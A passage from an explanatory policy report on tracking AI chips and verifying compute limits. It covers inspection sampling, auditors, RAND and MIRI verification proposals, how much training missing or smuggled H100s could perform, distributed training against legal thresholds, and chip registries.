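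| 3% | 95% | 99 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10% | about 3,000 |

A small programme of checks could quickly show whether the problem is large, but not whether it is tiny. If 100 checks found every chip in place, BIS could be fairly confident that less than about 3 per cent were missing. On a list of a million chips, that could still be nearly 30,000.

The calculation works only if the list is complete. If a smuggler's chips were never on it, inspectors could check every entry and find nothing wrong. In the late 1980s, international nuclear inspectors in Iraq concentrated on the facilities they knew about and failed to detect a secret weapons programme. A complete list of chips would have to include those sold through server builders and resellers as well as those Nvidia sold directly.

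An inspection also works only if the item examined is the one on the list. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that smugglers passed inspections by putting the real servers' labels on dummy servers. If so, inspecting a larger sample would only have produced more false confirmations.

The checks must also be spread over many sites, because missing chips tend to come from the same few buildings. Suppose a million chips are divided equally among 500 data centres, and 15 of those sites, or 3 per cent, have sent all their chips to China. If inspectors visit 10 sites at random, they have about a 26 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 15. Checking 1,000 chips at each site instead of 10 would not raise that chance.

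Inspectors would find more missing chips by going to suspicious sites first, but the results would overstate the loss rate for the whole list. BIS could sensibly use most visits to follow up warnings and reserve about 100 random checks a year to estimate how many chips are missing overall.

### Who would do the work

BIS could probably manage 100 random checks itself, but not thousands. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the bureau in fiscal 2027, and that money has to cover licensing as well as enforcement. Avellar and Grunewald expect BIS would still be short of resources even if Congress approved the full amount, and they note that its technology is out of date.

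The proposal is to use the cheapest check most often. Chips would answer timed signals continuously, an auditor would ask for a video walkthrough if the answers looked wrong, and an inspector would visit if the video did not resolve the problem. If 50 of 500 participating data centres gave unsatisfactory answers, auditors might clear 40 by video, leaving 10 for inspectors to visit. Chips in storage or offline would need a different order of checks because they could not answer the signals.

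Accredited auditors would do much of this work. If the exporter chose and paid its auditor, the auditor would have a reason to overlook problems, because the exporter could hire a more lenient one the next year. BIS could reduce this conflict of interest by assigning auditors itself and re-inspecting a few of their sites. It would also have to give auditors secure access to the confidential export filings so they knew what to look for.

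Auditors would also need permission to enter the building. BIS could make access a condition of a licence for the Jakarta firm's next order. The firm bought its first 50 servers without a licence, so an auditor could only ask for permission to inspect those.

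## What missing chips mean for monitoring compute use

An auditor with access to the Jakarta firm's building can count its servers, but some governments also want to know what such machines are computing. Several laws and treaty proposals set thresholds for compute, the amount of computing a developer uses to train an AI model. People who disagree about who should answer for chips also disagree about whether missing chips would make these rules unworkable or cause only errors that regulators can tolerate.

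Training a model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, and regulators use the total as a rough guide to how capable, and perhaps how dangerous, the model is. This guide is practical because anyone who knows how many chips a developer has and how long they ran can estimate how much training the developer could have done.

### Declared and undeclared chips

A regulator that relies on this guide needs a complete list of the relevant chips and a way to find out what the listed ones are doing. Suppose a country declares ten data centres, and inspectors establish exactly what every chip in them computed last year. If the country has an undeclared eleventh, the inspectors still know nothing about it.

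Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research institute RAND, divide the inspectors' job into four checks:

- Data centres report their large computing jobs truthfully.
- The jobs they report obey the rules.
- Known data centres do no large jobs that they leave out of their reports.
- Nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could break the rules.

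A monitoring scheme is only about as strong as its weakest check, because a government that wanted to cheat would look for the check that was easiest to evade. If inspectors had a 95 per cent chance of catching a violation in a declared data centre but only a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre, the government would build a hidden one, and raising the 95 per cent to 99 would make no difference.

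Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four checks. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use external devices, one to tap the data passing between chips and the other to measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, national intelligence services and interviews with staff.

Baker and colleagues list custody checks on randomly chosen chips as one way to rule out hidden data centres. If nearly every chip is where the records place it, too few remain to fill a large hidden data centre. Another way is to build servers that block prohibited work, but engineers have not yet made such servers secure against a determined government. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and inspections of suspicious sites only as supplements, because a government could put a data centre underground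 or divide it among many buildings.

Even complete custody records would leave some room to cheat. Suppose a declared data centre has 100,000 H100s, and inspectors estimate its workload from its power use with a 5 per cent error. Over 90 days, that error comes to 10.8 million chip-hours, as much as 5,000 extra chips could supply. A government could also combine a little unreported work at declared sites with a modest number of hidden chips. To allow for this, Baker and colleagues suggest a stricter threshold for each check than for the scheme as a whole.

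### Chips or buildings?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that tracking chips is a more reliable option for governments than looking for the data centres that house them.

A medium-sized cluster of AI chips is hard to spot. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centres worldwide already had a capacity of more than 10 megawatts when MIRI researchers wrote about the problem in 2024, so a site of that size would not stand out. The same computing power also needs less electricity every year. If performance per watt keeps improving by a factor of 1.6 a year, after three years newer chips will do the work of those 5,000 H100s on about 1.5 megawatts.

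A search for buildings would also find many that are irrelevant. In 2024, work other than AI used more than 80 per cent of data centres' electricity. Some of the buildings house secret government networks, which few countries would open to foreign inspectors. The most advanced chips, by contrast, come from a few factories, where governments could record them before they spread around the world.

The case for tracking chips from the factory is convincing for chips that have not been made yet, but less so for those already missing, because it is too late to track them that way. Finding the data centres that house them may be the only way to find them. The MIRI researchers recommend monitoring both chips and data centres. They also think that monitoring data centres may be enough for domestic regulation, where the regulator is dealing with companies rather than a government determined to hide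 something.

### What 111,000 missing chips could train

The gap at Megaspeed, about 111,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's count, is a realistic size to use in an example. Those chips may not be missing, so the calculation shows only what a stock of that size could do.

The amount of training depends on four things:

operations = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of that speed in use × time

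The example assumes that:

- one organisation has all the chips, in one well-connected cluster
- each H100-equivalent can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second
- the cluster averages 40 per cent of that speed, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data
- the cluster runs for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds

111,000 × 990 trillion × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.4 × 10^26 operations

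The estimate assumes 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI defines H100-equivalents by their speed at 8-bit operations, which is twice their 16-bit speed. If the organisation could do the whole run in 8-bit arithmetic at the same 40 per cent of peak speed, the total would double to 6.8 × 10^26 operations.

Meta's training of Llama 3.1-405B suggests that the 40 per cent figure is reasonable. Meta used 16,384 H100s and published data on hardware failures for 54 days of the training. The formula gives 3.0 × 10^25 operations for those 54 days, and Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 for the whole model.

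Two laws now in force use thresholds of this kind. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 requires developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations to publish certain information and report incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million. A US executive order also set its reporting threshold at 10^26 until January 2025. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban any new training run above 10^24.

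*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists these thresholds alongside Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5. The last two columns below use the example's assumptions.

| Threshold or model | Operations | Time needed with 111,000 H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty's ban | 10^24 | about 6 hours | 325 |
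| EU AI Act | 10^25 | under 3 days | 3,250 |
| GPT-4 (estimate) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 5 to 6 days | 6,800 |
| Llama 3.1-405B (reported) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 10 days | 12,300 |
| GPT-5 (estimate) | 6.6 × 10^25 | 17 days | 21,400 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | 26 days | 32,500 |

On these assumptions, the missing chips could do about five times as much computation in 90 days as GPT-5's training is thought to have needed. Later models may well have used more. Besides chips, a developer would need data, engineers and a good training method.

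The last column matters more for custody because a regulator could account for 90 per cent of the 111,000 chips and the missing ones would still be enough to exceed the EU's threshold three times over.

### Why scattered chips do less

In the example, all the chips are in one cluster, which is the most favourable case for whoever has them. But missing chips probably belong to many unconnected people, some of whom bought only a few hundred. On the same assumptions, a company with 300 H100s could do about 9 × 10^23 operations in 90 days, which is below every threshold in the table. Other missing chips may be broken, in storage or running chatbots.

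Even a single owner would get less out of chips spread across many sites than out of the same chips in one data centre. Chips training a model together have to keep combining their results, and the connections between buildings are usually much slower than those inside a data centre. The owner can let the chips wait for each other, which leaves some of their capacity unused. Or it can have them combine their results less often, but then the copies of the model at different sites diverge and some of the work is wasted.

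Distributed training, or training across several sites, is already normal practice with a few large sites and fast connections. Google trained its first Gemini models this way. The MIRI researchers give the example of 100,000 H100s divided among 20 data centres with 5,000 each. If regulators watched only sites with 100,000 chips, they would miss all 20. The split might raise the cost by, say, 30 per cent, which a government could easily afford.

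It is much less certain that anyone could train a leading model across hundreds of small sites. Rahman, who also works at MIRI, simulated this and concluded that distributed training could exceed every existing or proposed threshold, even if each site were too small to fall under any proposed registration rule. But in the main scenarios at 10^25 operations or more, scattering the hardware wasted over half its computing power. Rahman considers such projects uneconomic today and expects developers to try them only if regulation gives them a reason to.

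The simulation also goes well beyond what anyone has tested. The largest published run using the main technique took 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about half the draft treaty's limit and a twentieth of the EU's threshold. Rahman fitted the most important parts of the model to even smaller experiments. So it seems fairly safe to conclude that distributed training can exceed the lower thresholds, but not to rely on the figures for the largest runs. In the study's favour, Rahman found a weakness in a treaty drafted by colleagues at the same institute.

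Wasted computation still counts under the law, because the thresholds measure operations and not the quality of the resulting model. A project spread across separate sites could pass 10^26 operations and produce a model no better than one trained on a single cluster with half as many. A regulator who found the project would have a clear violation, though a less worrying one than you would expect from the operation count.

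### What a registry would change

A registry would be particularly useful against distributed training because it requires more chips than training in a single cluster. A developer that expected to waste three-quarters of its computing power would need four times as many chips as a rival with one cluster, and would have to keep them all off the register or explain their use. If registered chips also had to confirm their locations, it would be a warning sign if many stopped reporting at the same time.

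Rahman rates a registry with location checks as highly effective against companies and other private groups and moderately effective against governments, and thinks it would burden everyone else only slightly. Rahman gives the lowest rating to detecting distributed training from internet traffic, because the traffic is encrypted and easy to disguise. Rahman also proposes that registration thresholds count a cluster's memory as well as its speed, since more memory lets each site hold a larger model.

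Older chips would remain a problem because most lack the hardware for the strongest controls and will stay useful for years. Newer training methods can also combine different types of chips, so a developer could add old unregistered chips to a project that openly uses registered ones. The training run would then look smaller to inspectors than it was.

Rahman would therefore combine the registry with whistleblower rewards, short-notice inspections and ordinary investigation of large purchases. Spreading a project over hundreds of sites may hide it from satellites, but it requires more people to buy, install and repair the machines, and any of them could report it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, excluding staff at Microsoft, which supplied the computing infrastructure. Whistleblowing works less well against a government, which can choose loyal staff and punish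 anyone who talks.

### The case for tolerating a gap

Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a fairly small number of multinational companies own the vast majority of AI chips and keep them in a limited number of large data centres. They expect that a census could cover nearly all of these chips without much difficulty. Proving that no government had a secret data centre would be very hard, but they think the unaccounted-for computing power could fall to about the level of other minor sources, such as gaming hardware.

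The largest training projects are also the hardest to hide. Based on the MIRI researchers' figure for 5,000 H100s, a cluster of 100,000 would need about 120 megawatts, all of which the operator would have to remove as heat. Outside analysts can already estimate the capacity of large sites, including Chinese ones. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7 per cent of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

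Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up only about 3 per cent of the world's stock. If the main concern is the most advanced models, the developers to watch are those with the most computing power, and they are mostly well-known companies. Aarne and Petrie argue that rules need only keep up with the most advanced models as they improve. Developers with less computing power will eventually match today's best models, but by then the leading developers will have had time to use even better ones to build defences.

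That argument depends on the defences arriving in time. Better training methods let developers do more with the same chips, by a factor of about three a year according to an estimate the MIRI researchers cite. A model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 two years later. As the world's total grows, a fixed stock of missing chips becomes a smaller share of it, but the models that stock can train become more capable. The missing chips therefore matter less to a regulator who wants to monitor the leading developers, but more to one who wants to stop anyone from gaining a particular dangerous capability.

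Even so, Aarne and Petrie want a registry, partly so that inspectors can notice anyone building up a stockpile.

### Where the gap is

Epoch AI's 3 per cent error consists entirely of chips smuggled into one country, and amounts to about as much computing power as xAI had at the end of 2025. An error of the same size would be harmless if it were spread evenly, because each data centre's list would be only slightly wrong and nobody could do much with the few chips missing in each country.

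Foreign monitoring is also weakest where the missing chips are. A cloud company in Virginia or Warsaw will usually let an auditor in, and its chips are probably already on the list, but a buyer of smuggled chips in Shenzhen has a strong reason to keep them off an American list. More audits of cooperative companies would raise the worldwide coverage figure without finding any of the missing chips.

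Still, the smuggled chips seem to be spread across many companies, whereas xAI's were under one management. A Chinese government that wanted a secret training project might also prefer legally bought or domestic chips, which make up most of the country's supply, to smuggled ones collected from hundreds of owners. The missing chips matter most if a few buyers have most of them. The large cases suggest this is possible, but nobody has published a list of the final buyers.

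### How much error each kind of rule can tolerate

The same gap can be trivial under one rule and fatal under another.

| Type of rule | What the government has to know | How much missing hardware it can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic reporting law | Which developers trained large models and how much computing they used | A lot, if the developers are known companies |
| Export control | Which chips have reached restricted countries and companies | A small share of what the restricted country has |
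| Treaty limiting training | That no country has enough undeclared chips for a prohibited run | Less than one prohibited run would need |

Domestic laws like SB 53 depend mainly on companies reporting honestly. Few companies train the largest models, and they want to sell them, so a regulator can see the product, ask how much computing went into it and compare the answer with cloud bills. The developer's staff would also know if the answer was false. A stolen server in Jakarta makes almost no difference to these checks. The laws are weaker against a model that a company trains secretly and uses only internally, but even then the regulator would usually start with the company rather than a missing chip.

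**Export controls.** The United States restricts chip exports to limit China's total computing power, so the controls can partly succeed even if some chips are smuggled in. But by Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips make up about a third of China's stock. A count that misses that many chips makes it hard for American officials to judge whether the policy is working.

Custody records would also leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk argues that without know-your-customer checks or something similar, the US government cannot know how China is using computing power or how companies get around existing rules.

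Countries that agreed to limit training by treaty would each worry that another was cheating, so they would need much better information. Scher and colleagues would also have inspectors monitor smaller training runs, above 10^22 operations. Their treaty would allow at most 16 H100s together outside monitored sites. On the assumptions of the earlier example, those chips would reach the monitoring threshold in 18 days but would need five years to reach the level at which training is banned. The danger therefore comes from many such groups of chips working together, since one alone is not much of a threat.

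If the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled were still missing when such a treaty took effect, they would be about 2,000 times the 325 needed to complete a prohibited training run in 90 days. Most of them would be in China, one of the two countries that would lead the treaty. China could help find them, but the United States would have to trust or verify its count.

Negotiators could make monitoring easier by choosing a higher limit. Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, but suggest that a threshold of hundreds of thousands might be more practical. They also expect external sensors to work best in the early years of an agreement, when a fairly large error may be acceptable. With a limit of 10^27 operations, even a single cluster containing all the chips in the Megaspeed gap could not exceed the limit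 in 90 days. But that limit would also let every country openly train a model with 15 times the computing that GPT-5 is thought to have used.
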